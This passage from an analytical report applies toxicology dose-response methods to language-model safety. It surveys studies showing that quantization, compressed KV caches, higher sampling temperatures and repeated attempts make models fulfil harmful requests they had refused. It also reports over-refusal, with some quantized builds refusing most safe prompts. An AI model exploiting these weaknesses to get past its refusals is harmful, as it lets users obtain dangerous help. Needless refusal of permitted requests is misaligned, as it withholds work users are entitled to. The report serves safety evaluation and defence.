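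If the researcher uses noise power as the dose instead, the required k halves to 3.4, which the prior allows. Whether a default designed for chemicals excludes the correct curve can therefore depend on how the researcher defines the dose.

One remedy is to add a curve that rises smoothly up to some dose, jumps by an amount estimated from the data, and then continues to rise. For Gemma, the data would place the jump between 3 and 2 bits but could not locate it more precisely. Operators who can only choose whole bits don't need to know the shape of the curve between those two settings. They can keep to 3 bits if an added risk of about 1 percent is acceptable.

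### When harm falls again

More seriously, EFSA's curves for yes-or-no outcomes can only rise, so they can't fit a model like Llama-3.2-3B, whose 4-bit build complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original. Kaya also found a decrease on a second set of harmful requests, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to one test. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can strengthen or weaken refusals.

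The direction of the effect can also change between precisions. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with under 2 billion parameters. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell by 10.2 percentage points at 8 bits and rose by 18.5 at 4 bits. However, the two builds used different methods, and only the 8-bit method rounds the model's intermediate calculations as well as its weights. The builds may therefore be closer to two different treatments than to two doses of the same one.

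EFSA's curves for yes-or-no outcomes also approach a probability of 1 at very high doses. Aerts and colleagues considered it biologically implausible that some animals would escape harm at any dose. But a language model's rate of harmful compliance could quite plausibly level off below 1, because a small model may not know how to do what some requests ask, even if it never refuses. The rate could also rise at first and then fall, because a badly damaged model writes gibberish.

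Some of the compliance that Xu and colleagues counted may have been gibberish. When they compressed the working memory of Qwen2.5-7B to 6 bits, its perplexity rose 1,803-fold, and its score on a test of following simple instructions fell from 69.5 to 16.8 percent.

Averaging cannot correct an error that every candidate curve shares. The weights always add up to 1, even if none of the curves fits the data. More and colleagues therefore compare the best curve with a "full" model that gives each dose its own response rate. This check would detect a large fall in a study with many prompts, but it can't detect a fall between builds that nobody tested.

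### Counting incoherent replies separately

A better approach is to sort replies into refusals, harmful compliance and incoherent text. If I(d) is the share of replies that are incoherent and c(d) is the share of coherent replies that comply, then

harmful compliance = (1 − I(d)) × c(d).

Both shares can rise steadily while their combined result rises and falls, as in this invented example.

| Precision | Incoherent replies | Compliance among coherent replies | Harmful compliance overall |
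|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 bits | 1% | 10% | 9.9% |
| 3 bits | 10% | 40% | 36% |
| 2 bits | 90% | 70% | 7% |

The standard curves could describe either of the middle columns. But if a researcher tests the same number of prompts at each precision and fits the last column with a curve that can only rise, the best fit is about 21.5 percent at both 3 and 2 bits, which greatly understates the harm at 3 bits. A study that skipped 3 bits would miss the peak and might conclude that even 2 bits was nearly safe. The benchmark dose should be the first dose at which harmful compliance reaches the benchmark response, and a later fall shouldn't count in the setting's favour.

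Three categories may still be too few, because some replies are coherent but neither refuse nor help. Abbas and colleagues used human labels to correct the results of a keyword detector, which had recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. They estimate that 2.6 of those points were shifts to harmful compliance, 1.0 were shifts to other harmless replies, and 1.1 were detector errors. The labels were also uncertain. When two people sorted 100 replies into four categories, their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

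A model can also start refusing safe prompts and complying with unsafe ones at the same time. When quantized to 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2 percent of safe prompts, up from 2.0 percent, and complied with 54.9 percent of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. A curve fitted only to the overall refusal rate could hide both changes, so researchers need separate curves for safe and unsafe prompts.

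### Borrowing information from other models

If one model has too few builds to reveal its curve, results from other models might help. A hierarchical analysis assumes that the models' benchmark doses come from a common distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation ω. If a model's own estimate is x, with standard error s, the combined estimate is

(x/s² + μ/ω²) / (1/s² + 1/ω²).

Suppose a model's own benchmark dose is 3 bits with a standard error of 0.5, and the average across models is 4.5 bits. If models typically differ from that average by 0.5 bits, the estimate that combines the two is 3.75 bits. If they typically differ by 1.5 bits, it is 3.15 bits, so the other models barely affect it. The wider spread seems more realistic, since the models that Xu and colleagues tested began to collapse at points ranging from 6 bits down to 2. With that spread, the 90 percent range for an untested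 model would be about 2 to 7 bits, so the model would still need to be tested.

Borrowing can work well when studies are similar. Aerts and colleagues used four earlier studies of lung weight in mice to build a prior for a fifth, and the ratio of BMDU to BMDL fell from 69 to 13. All five studies involved chemicals thought to act the same way. Kaya's Llama and Qwen models, however, shifted in opposite directions at 4 bits, so a shared prior could make both estimates more precise but less accurate. Even for chemicals, how similar studies must be to share a prior is an open question.

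## Is there a setting below which no harm occurs?

The standard curves for yes-or-no harms imply that any dose above zero adds some risk. In a threshold model, doses below a certain level add none. In the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, the added risk is proportional to dose down to zero. Suppose a model is quantized to 8 bits and the copy passes every safety test its developer can run. If the threshold is above this dose of quantization, the copy is as safe as the original. If LNT holds, the copy fulfils slightly more harmful requests, and on a service with millions of users, even an increase too small to measure would produce a steady number of additional harmful answers.

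### The case for a threshold

Some harms clearly have thresholds. Radiation burns the skin only if it kills many cells in a short time, so keeping the dose too low to do that prevents burns altogether. It is less clear whether cancer has a threshold, because a single damaged cell might be enough to start it. But cells repair damaged DNA, and the liver breaks down many chemicals before they reach other organs. If repair keeps up with all the damage below some rate, cancer risk would start to rise only above that rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in July 2026, describes cells' response to low doses as complex and probably adaptive. Estimates based on high doses do not fully account for that response.

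Repair produces a threshold only if it removes all the damage at low doses. If cells repaired 99 percent of the damage at every dose, the risk would be a hundredth as large but still proportional to dose.

Thresholds can also turn out to be lower than scientists thought. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats cataracts as a threshold effect, and international advisers put the threshold for the lens of the eye at about 0.5 gray. But evidence is growing that damage occurs at lower doses than earlier estimates suggested, and some research indicates that cataracts may have no threshold.

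### The case for a straight line to zero

The best argument against a threshold for cancer starts from the cases that occur anyway. Crump and colleagues made it in 1976. Suppose that the chance of cancer depends on the total damage from all causes, and that a chemical adds to damage already under way. If x₀ is the background damage, measured in the same units as the dose d, then

P(d) = F(x₀ + d) ≈ F(x₀) + F′(x₀) × d

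for small d. F can be any smooth rising curve. The extra risk is roughly proportional to dose because a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight.

For example, suppose the chance of cancer is 1 percent times the fourth power of the total damage, and the dose adds to a background damage of 1. A dose of 0.1 then adds 0.46 percentage points of risk and a dose of 0.01 adds 0.041, so a tenth of the dose adds about a tenth of the risk. If the chemical acted through a separate process with the same curve, a dose of 0.1 would add only 0.0001 percentage points, and a tenth of that dose would add one ten-thousandth as much.

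The argument works even if every person has a threshold. Background causes have already pushed some people past theirs, so unless thresholds are very unevenly spread, other people must be just short of theirs.

It depends on the chemical adding to the same process that causes the background cases, and it doesn't justify extending a line from high doses. In the example, a dose of 2 adds 80 points, and a straight line from there to zero would overstate the risk of very small doses tenfold.

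Observational studies can't easily settle whether there is a dose below which no harm occurs. The commission estimates that 100 millirem of radiation a year, about a sixth of what the average American receives from all sources, would raise the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. By the sample-size formula used earlier for prompts, a study would need to follow about 206,000 people in each group until they died to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. At a tenth of the dose, it would need about 20 million in each group, and differences in smoking or diet between the groups could still hide the effect.

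The available evidence leans towards a linear relationship between radiation dose and cancer risk. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray, below which chance variation hides any effect. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, two large studies of radiation workers have so far found linear associations with some cancers even at low doses, and nobody has established a threshold.

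### What regulators do about it

The commission adopted LNT in 1991 as a policy choice because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. It paired its dose limits with the ALARA principle, under which operators keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when it is already below the limit. The principle makes sense under LNT because every reduction prevents some harm, whereas under a threshold model, reductions below the threshold prevent none.

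In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports that the commission kept LNT because it found no alternative ready for use in regulation, but proposed to drop ALARA. The public limit would stay at 100 millirem a year above background. Operators would not have to reduce public doses already under 25 millirem, and between 25 and 100 they could weigh the cost of a reduction against its benefit. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that in practice people had reduced doses as far as possible rather than as far as was reasonable. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, doubted that public doses, now well under 25 millirem, would stay there without pressure from regulators.

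The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). In July the commission expected to finish its own rule within months, but searches up to early December 2026 found no final version.

Chemical regulators have handled the same uncertainty in different ways. Under EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, assessors draw a straight line from the point of departure to zero if a chemical directly causes mutations or if nobody knows how it acts. They can use a threshold approach if there is good evidence of another mechanism. For substances that damage DNA and cause cancer, EFSA instead compares the BMDL for a 10 percent response with people's intake, and doesn't estimate a risk at that intake. COT explains that EFSA distrusted estimates of low-dose cancer risk because they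 varied widely with the choice of curve, often with no biological reason to prefer one curve.

### A threshold for each prompt

Language models offer a way to see how both sides could be partly right. Toxicologists call the smallest dose that harms a particular animal its tolerance. Each animal has a sharp threshold, but tolerances vary, so the share of animals harmed rises smoothly:

P(d) = share of animals with a tolerance of d or less.

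If the logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal distribution, this is the log-probit curve.

A refusal at a temperature of zero has a threshold of this kind, because the answer changes only when rounding error exceeds the refusal's margin over a compliant answer. The response curve for a set of prompts looks like a threshold if their margins are similar, and becomes more gradual as the margins vary more. Suppose the margins average 10 units, and each bit of precision removed doubles the rounding error's push towards compliance, from 5 to 10 and then to 20. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1, the share of prompts that fail goes from practically zero to 50 percent and then to 100. If the standard deviation is 4, it goes from 11 to 50 to 99 percent.

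The whole set has a true threshold only if no prompt has a margin close to zero. That seems unlikely in real use, because a request can be worded in endless ways and people who write jailbreak prompts try to shrink the margin. At higher temperatures, even a single prompt has no threshold. In the earlier example with two possible openings and a temperature of 1, reducing the refusal's lead from 2 to 1.9 raises the chance of a compliant opening from 11.9 to 13.0 percent.

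Rounding error can also push some prompts towards refusal and others towards compliance. Let f be the density of margins across all prompts, with refusals above zero and compliant answers below. If the errors are random, with a small standard deviation σ, then

share flipping from refusal to compliance ≈ 0.4 × f(0) × σ

net rise in compliance ≈ ½ × f′(0) × σ²,

where f(0) is the density at the boundary and f′(0) is how fast it rises towards the refusal side. Halving the error halves the flips but quarters the net harm, because nearly as many prompts flip the other way. If the error instead pushes every prompt towards compliance by the same small amount μ, the net rise is f(0) × μ, which is proportional to the error. This fits Kaya's results, in which real rounding error had a nearly linear effect and random error of the same size had almost none on average.

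### Eleven models with compressed working memory

The most extensive evidence on sudden failures comes from Xu and colleagues, who quantized the KV cache of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and left the weights at 16 bits. They used 1,894 prompts from five test sets, including 520 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 320 prompts from HarmBench. The rest included safe requests that look dangerous and tests of following instructions. The models always took the top-scoring token, and the researchers used a classifier called WildGuard to label each reply as a refusal or not.

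Their main measure is the share of the 16-bit model's refusals that turn into compliance. The table shows it for AdvBench, along with the net change in the refusal rate and the change in perplexity at 3 bits.

| Model | Flipped at 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Net change in refusals at 3 bits (points) | Perplexity at 3 bits (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | −79.6 | 10,700 |
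| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | −46.1 | 9.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | −41.1 | 4.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | −17.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | +0.4 | 1.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | +4.8 | 2.6 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | +3.2 | 4.8 |
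| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | −0.7 | 1.5 |

Xu and colleagues put the onset of collapse anywhere from 6 bits, for Qwen2.5-7B, down to 2 bits, and conclude that no bit width is safe for every model. The onset marks where the change became large, and in most of the models a few refusals had already flipped before the collapse. The onset also seems to depend heavily on the cut-off, since one of their figure captions gives Qwen's as 8 bits instead of 6. Five models had no flips at 8 bits, but with about 500 refusals per model, this only rules out flip rates above roughly 0.6 percent.

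Gemma's jump from 0.8 to 91.8 percent looks most like a threshold, but a tolerance distribution would also produce it if the margins were very similar. The step size grows by a factor of 2.3 between 3 and 2 bits, so on a log-probit curve about two thirds of Gemma's refusals would have tolerances within a factor of 1.25 of the median. For Yi-1.5-9B between 4 and 3 bits, the same share would be within a factor of 2.7.

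The result for Mistral-7B, which Xu and colleagues use as their main example of a silent failure, is less alarming than its lost refusals suggest. At 4 bits, the model complied with about 50 of the 328 requests it had refused at 16 bits (15.2 percent), while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. But it also refused about 44 requests that it had fulfilled at 16 bits, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1 to 61.9 percent, an extra risk of 1.8 percent. Mistral refuses far fewer of these requests at baseline than Gemma does, so it probably has more prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying, where small errors cause flips in both directions.

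Results from other models are stronger evidence that perplexity is a poor guide to changes in refusal. At 3 bits, perplexity rose almost fivefold in both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but Llama refused slightly more of the harmful requests than before, while Phi's refusal rate fell by over 40 points. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate fell by 17 points even though its perplexity rose by only a quarter.

The failure also occurs in ordinary serving software. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and stored the cache in two 8-bit floating-point formats, which use some of their bits for the scale of each number and so have fewer for its exact value. The coarser format, e5m2, can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 from 1 up to 2. Storing the cache in e5m2 turned 30 of 99 refusals into compliance, and the finer format, e4m3, turned 7. Simulated 8-bit storage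 with evenly spaced values had flipped only 0.2 percent of refusals. An operator who knew only that the model was "safe at 8 bits" could have chosen a format that lost almost a third of its refusals.

### Why one bit can matter so much

Xu and colleagues explain the differences between models by where each one stores the information it uses to refuse. A few components of the key and value vectors, called outlier channels, take much larger values than the other channels. If all the channels share one scale, the outliers enlarge the step for every channel, as an outlier weight does within its group. Suppose an outlier channel spans 100 units and a channel needed for refusals spans 5. At 4 bits, the shared step is 100 / 15 = 6.7 units, so the refusal channel's range fits inside one step and its signal mostly disappears. With its own scale, the refusal channel would have a step of 5 / 15 = 0.33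 units.

They tested this by quantizing the most sensitive layer of each model in both ways and calculating

reduction = 1 − (flips with separate scales) / (flips with a shared scale).

The reduction was 100 percent for Gemma and 54.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. A large reduction suggests that the refusal channels are not outliers, so finer scales should protect them. In Gemma, using one scale for every 64 channels cut the share of refusals that flipped at 2 bits from 91.8 to 2.7 percent. In Qwen, finer scales barely helped at 4 bits, but keeping the first two of its 28 layers at 16 bits cut flips from 90.3 to 1.9 percent and enlarged the cache by only 7 percent. As with quantized weights, the apparent threshold therefore depends on the format as well as the bit width.

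The explanation for why the collapse is so steep is weaker. Xu and colleagues argue that if one layer controls refusals, all the margins depend on that layer and should be similar, whereas if refusals are spread over many layers, the margins should vary more and refusals should fail gradually. They call this a heuristic because it assumes that layers contribute independently. Mixtral doesn't fit this argument well, since its sensitivity was spread over 19 of 32 layers but flips still jumped from 11.4 to 93.1 percent between 3 and 2 bits. Xu and colleagues also suggest that refusals are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the model's internal state as a whole, but this range depends on an assumption about how little of the signal's energy the refusal directions carry.

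Their formula for the share of flipped refusals also doesn't fit the results for Qwen and Gemma, which lost over 90 percent of their refusals. The formula averages Φ(−m/σ), the chance that random noise of size σ flips a refusal with margin m, over the refused prompts. This chance is less than one half for any positive margin, so the predicted share is always below one half. Either the error consistently pushes these models towards compliance, or their text breaks down in a way that the classifier counts as compliance.

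There is evidence for both explanations. At 4 bits, Qwen's perplexity was about 45,000, so it probably couldn't write usable instructions. The classifier labelled only 10 percent of its replies to AdvBench requests as refusals, but 97 percent of its replies to a set of safe requests. A model that couldn't tell safe requests from harmful ones would refuse both about equally often, so the classifier may have been labelling broken text according to the prompt. But two people who checked the labels counted nonsense as refusal, and with their corrections Qwen's flip rate was still 90.5 percent. They checked 200 replies from four models, which is too few to rule out mislabelling.

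### A straight line on which scale?

The linear no-threshold (LNT) model needs a scale for measuring dose. Radiation has a natural one, because half the dose means about half as many tracks of energy through the cells, but quantization does not. A threshold will appear whether researchers measure bits, step size or noise power, but a relationship that is linear in step size is curved in noise power, and vice versa.

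Phi-3.5-mini's stereotyped answers have already shown that step size and noise power give different predictions when the line starts from the 3-bit result. A regulator would start it from the benchmark dose, which was 3.42 bits for a 10 percent response. At b bits, a straight line from there to zero predicts roughly

10% × 2^−(b − 3.42) if the dose is step size

10% × 4^−(b − 3.42) if the dose is noise power.

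| Precision | Observed | Predicted from step size | Predicted from noise power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 3.4% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 6 bits | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.28% |
| 8 bits | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

Both lines are "linear no-threshold" models, but their predictions at 8 bits differ by a factor of more than 20. The noise-power line is closer to the observed share at 4 bits, and the step-size line is closer at 6 and 8 bits. But if random changes accounted for 0.4 percentage points at every precision, the observed shares would fall to 3.0, 0.9 and 0.1 percent at 4, 6 and 8 bits, and neither line would fit well.

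The margins suggest which scale to try first. A steady push towards compliance should cause net harm in proportion to step size, while purely random error should cause net harm in proportion to noise power. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error dominates would be safer using step size, because it predicts the higher risk at every precision above that of the benchmark dose.

### Two different straight lines

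Regulators who use the linear no-threshold (LNT) model for chemicals usually draw a straight line from a dose with a measured effect down to zero. If the true curve bends upwards, this line lies above it and overstates the risk of low doses. A line that extends the slope near zero to higher doses lies below such a curve, so it understates the risk of those doses and puts the benchmark dose too high.

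Suppose the extra risk at dose d is 0.01d + 0.02d². The slope at zero is 0.01, so a tangent there reaches 10 percent at a dose of 10, while the curve reaches 10 percent at a dose of 2. A limit based on the tangent would be five times too lax. A straight line from zero to the curve at the correct benchmark dose would give 5 percent at a dose of 1, where the true extra risk is 3 percent.

Hait (2026), in *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?*, gives a general formula for the size of this error. Let a be the response at the starting point minus the target, b the slope there and q the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Then, for a curve with constant bend,

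(true distance to the target) / (distance by the tangent) = 2 / (1 + √(1 − u)), where u = 2qa / b².

In the example, a is −0.1, b is 0.01 and q is 0.04, so u is −80 and the ratio is 2 / (1 + 9) = 0.2. Hait shows that the tangent puts the dose too low by a factor of less than two if the curve bends away from the target, but can put it too high by any factor if the curve bends towards the target.

Developers can easily make the same mistake with quantized models, since most of their data comes from mild settings. Gemma's flip rate was 0.8 percent at 3 bits. Scaling that rate in proportion to step size predicts 1.9 percent at 2 bits, and scaling it in proportion to noise power predicts 4.4 percent, but the measured rate was 91.8 percent. A straight line can give a rough and usually cautious estimate between a tested build and the baseline, but it shouldn't be used to justify a lower precision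 than anyone has tested.

### When a small dose seems to help

Some scientists reject both models for radiation and argue that low doses are beneficial, perhaps because slight damage stimulates repair. Toxicologists call this pattern hormesis. In 2015, three petitions asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to abandon LNT, partly on these grounds. Their requests included raising the public dose limit from 0.1 to 10 rem a year. The commission rejected the petitions in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), because it saw no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for protection rules, and none of the main scientific advisory bodies supported it.

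Quantized models can show a similar dip in harm. Xu and colleagues found that three models refused more HarmBench requests at 3 bits than at 16, but far fewer at 2 bits.

| Model | Harmful requests refused at 16, 3 and 2 bits | Safe requests refused at 16, 3 and 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3%, 76.6%, 34.7% | 7.6%, 30.4%, 85.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4%, 78.1%, 50.0% | 12.0%, 22.4%, 82.4% |
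| Yi-1.5-34B | 50.6%, 57.8%, 24.1% | 4.4%, 14.8%, 92.4% |

All three models that appeared to benefit also refused many more safe requests. Llama gained 11 points on harmful requests but refused another 23 percent of the safe ones, so it had become more reluctant to answer in general rather than better at recognising harm.

At 3 bits, Llama fulfilled about 25 of the 209 HarmBench requests that it had refused at 16 bits, and refused about 61 others that it had fulfilled at 16 bits. Harmful requests were therefore less likely to be fulfilled overall, but a person who tried both builds would have more requests fulfilled than with either build alone.

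Mixtral seemed to be an exception. At 3 bits, its refusal rate rose by 4.8 percentage points on the harmful requests in AdvBench and by only 0.8 points on the safe ones. But it refused slightly fewer of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so the improvement didn't carry over to a second benchmark.

Cell repair has been proposed as a mechanism for radiation hormesis, but quantizing a model triggers no comparable process that would strengthen its refusals. The simpler explanation is that rounding errors can shift a model's behavior in either direction by chance, as Kaya's reversed errors suggested, so a benefit at one precision may not appear at the next. A developer who finds a build that refuses more should therefore count its extra risk as zero rather than subtract the benefit from the harm at another setting.

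## How does safety change with temperature and with context length?

The risk at a given temperature also depends on how many times someone asks, and the risk at a given context length depends on what the text contains. Temperature, which the operator sets, and context length, which is counted in tokens, are therefore incomplete descriptions of the dose, even though neither changes the weights. Bit width is also ambiguous, because different formats with the same number of bits produce different errors.

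### What a higher temperature does to a refusal

Suppose again that only two openings are possible, and that the refusal outscores the compliant opening by a margin m. The softmax, the formula given earlier for turning scores into probabilities at temperature T, then makes the chance of a compliant opening

1 / (1 + exp(m/T)).

| Temperature | Margin 4 | Margin 1 | Margin −1 | Margin −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
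| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 12% | 88% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 27% | 73% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 38% | 62% | 88% |

A firm refusal, with a margin of 4, almost never fails at a temperature of 0.5. Doubling the temperature to 1 makes failure 54 times as likely, though the chance is still under 2 percent. When the margin is negative, the model complies at a temperature of zero, and raising the temperature makes compliance less likely.

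In a test set with equal numbers of these four prompts, average compliance would be 50 percent at every temperature. A researcher who looked only at the average would see no effect, even though at temperature 1, one reply in seven would start differently from the reply at temperature 0.

For a prompt that the model refuses at zero, solving the formula for T gives the benchmark dose:

T = m / ln((1 − BMR) / BMR).

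With a benchmark response of 1 percent, the benchmark dose is a temperature of 0.87 for a margin of 4 and 0.22 for a margin of 1. The benchmark dose for a whole test set therefore depends heavily on how many of its prompts are borderline.

Sampling at temperature T is mathematically the same as adding a certain kind of random noise to every score and picking the highest total. With two openings, the noise in the margin between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8T, so the earlier results for random rounding error also apply. At low temperatures, doubling T should roughly double the share of answers that flip and quadruple the net change in compliance. Unlike a rounding error, which stays the same every time the model runs, the sampling noise is new for every reply.

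Operators often combine a high temperature with a rule that discards unlikely tokens, which keeps the text coherent. One such rule, min-p, discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is one tenth and the rule is applied after the temperature, a compliant opening whose logit is 4 below the top token's has zero probability until the temperature reaches 1.74, where its probability jumps to 9 percent. The softmax alone has no such threshold, so a researcher who reports a temperature needs to report the cut-off as well.

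### How much refusals change in tests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the replies as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts got more than one label across the 20 replies. The table shows how many prompts got more than one label across the five replies at a single temperature.

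| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Some of these flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal cuts the average across all 20 replies from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. The judge also added some flips because it ran at a temperature of 1. It gave inconsistent labels for 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen2.5-7B had written exactly the same reply five times at a temperature of zero.

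A temperature of zero is not always a clean control either, because a model can still give different replies to the same prompt. At that setting, Llama-3.1-8B wrote five identical replies to 73.4 percent of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 17.6 percent. Larsen attributes the variation to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic when the software handles requests in batches. Kaya's 100 repeated replies were all identical, so the amount of variation probably depends on how the operator serves the model.

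Flips became more common as the temperature rose, but full compliance did not. It was lowest, at 3.0 percent, when the temperature was 1. Larsen suggests that some replies at this temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. In the two-option model, a higher temperature also turns some compliant answers into refusals, which could explain the low rate. Replies could also have moved from full to partial compliance.

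Prompts whose harm is debatable were the least stable. In an exploratory breakdown, 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. A test set with many copyright requests would therefore make a model look much more sensitive to temperature than a set about self-harm.

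The Llama-based models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, which fits the two-option model less well. After one kind of training, copies of the same model fulfilled 73 to 82 percent of harmful requests, depending on the random seed. When a model complies this often, most margins are probably negative, so a higher temperature should usually reduce compliance. One possible reason it didn't is that a reply can begin as a refusal and still comply later.

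The rise is uncertain. The researchers trained five copies of each model, and the ranges of the copies' scores at the two temperatures overlapped, so a study of a single copy could have found the opposite. They also used min-p sampling, which removed any token less than one tenth as likely as the most likely one. If their software applied min-p after temperature, then at a temperature of 0.7 it would have removed any opening whose logit was more than 1.6 below the highest, which may have hidden part of the effect.

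There is no agreed baseline temperature either. The same study lists published safety tests that used temperatures from 0.01 to 1. If a developer tested its model at 1, running the model at 0 departs from the baseline build, even though it removes the randomness.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested higher temperatures on seven models, using cut-off rules to keep the text coherent. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9 percent of the time on prompts they had refused at temperature 0, with a range of 84.0 to 97.9 percent across models. About half of the 2,650 prompts were ones a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals were improvements.

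### Asking more than once

If a model complies with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it refuses k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one compliant reply is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the refusal with a margin of 4, this chance passes one half after 39 tries at a temperature of 1 and about 2,070 tries at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, asking again usually adds little to the chance because the model gives the same or nearly the same reply.

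The number of tries acts like the duration of an exposure. When p is small, the formula is close to 1 − exp(−pk), so the risk depends only on p multiplied by k. This is similar to Haber's rule in toxicology, which says that the harm from some inhaled gases depends on concentration multiplied by time. The formula is also the quantal-linear curve, with the number of tries as the dose. It has no threshold, and its shape follows from assuming that the tries are independent rather than from a guess about mechanism.

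The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Using the average p for a whole test set overstates the risk, because a few weak prompts usually account for most failures. Suppose 80 percent of prompts never fail and 20 percent fail on 40 percent of tries. The average failure rate is 8 percent, which would imply that 57 percent of prompts fail at least once in ten tries, but only about 20 percent do. Howard and colleagues found the same pattern in the models they tested. At a temperature of 2, the models lost about 8 percent of their refusals on average, but only 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got a coherent non-refusal at least once in ten tries.

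Larsen estimates that a persistent user would need a median of 2 tries to get full compliance. This estimate covers only the 454 of 3,504 model-prompt combinations in which at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. In about half of these, the model complied in at least every second reply, so it was hardly refusing even on a single try. The other 3,050 combinations may still be unsafe, since 20 replies without full compliance only rule out compliance rates above about 14 percent.

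A limit meant to hold against persistent users needs a very small benchmark response. Keeping the chance of compliance below 1 percent over 100 tries requires a rate below about 0.01 percent per try. Confirming that rate for a single prompt would take about 30,000 replies without a failure. An operator who hosts a model can fix its temperature and cap the number of tries, but can't control either setting when someone runs a downloaded copy.

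Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep a high temperature without losing refusals. Their software first starts the reply at a temperature of zero. If the reply starts as a refusal and continues as one, the software returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples a new reply at the high temperature. At a temperature of 2, the method preserved 98.3 percent of refusals on average and added only 2 to 4 percent to the typical response time for other prompts. The method should also protect against repeated attempts with the same prompt, because a prompt that triggers a refusal at zero should trigger one again.

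### When a temperature of zero does worse

Low temperatures can also cause failures. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about documents in their context, using 172 billion tokens in total. With a context of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B ran on until it hit the length limit in 14.1 percent of replies at a temperature of 0, 10.6 percent at 0.4, 6.3 percent at 0.7 and 2.1 percent at 1. Roig explains that a model that always picks the most likely token cannot escape a repeating pattern, whereas random choices can break it.

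The evidence that higher temperatures also reduce false answers is weaker, and the results slightly favour a temperature of zero. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. A temperature of zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, nearly twice as many as chance would predict. Roig emphasises the other 48, in which a temperature above zero did best. But three of the four temperatures tested were above zero, so one of them should have done best in about 68 combinations if temperature made no difference.

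### Separating length from content

When toxicologists dissolve a chemical in corn oil before giving it to rats, they give the control group the oil alone, so that they don't mistake an effect of the oil for an effect of the chemical. Studies of long contexts need a similar control. Random words, relevant documents and text that contains a harmful request can all fill 100,000 tokens, but they can affect safety differently. Researchers can separate the effects of content from the effect of length only by comparing different contents at the same length.

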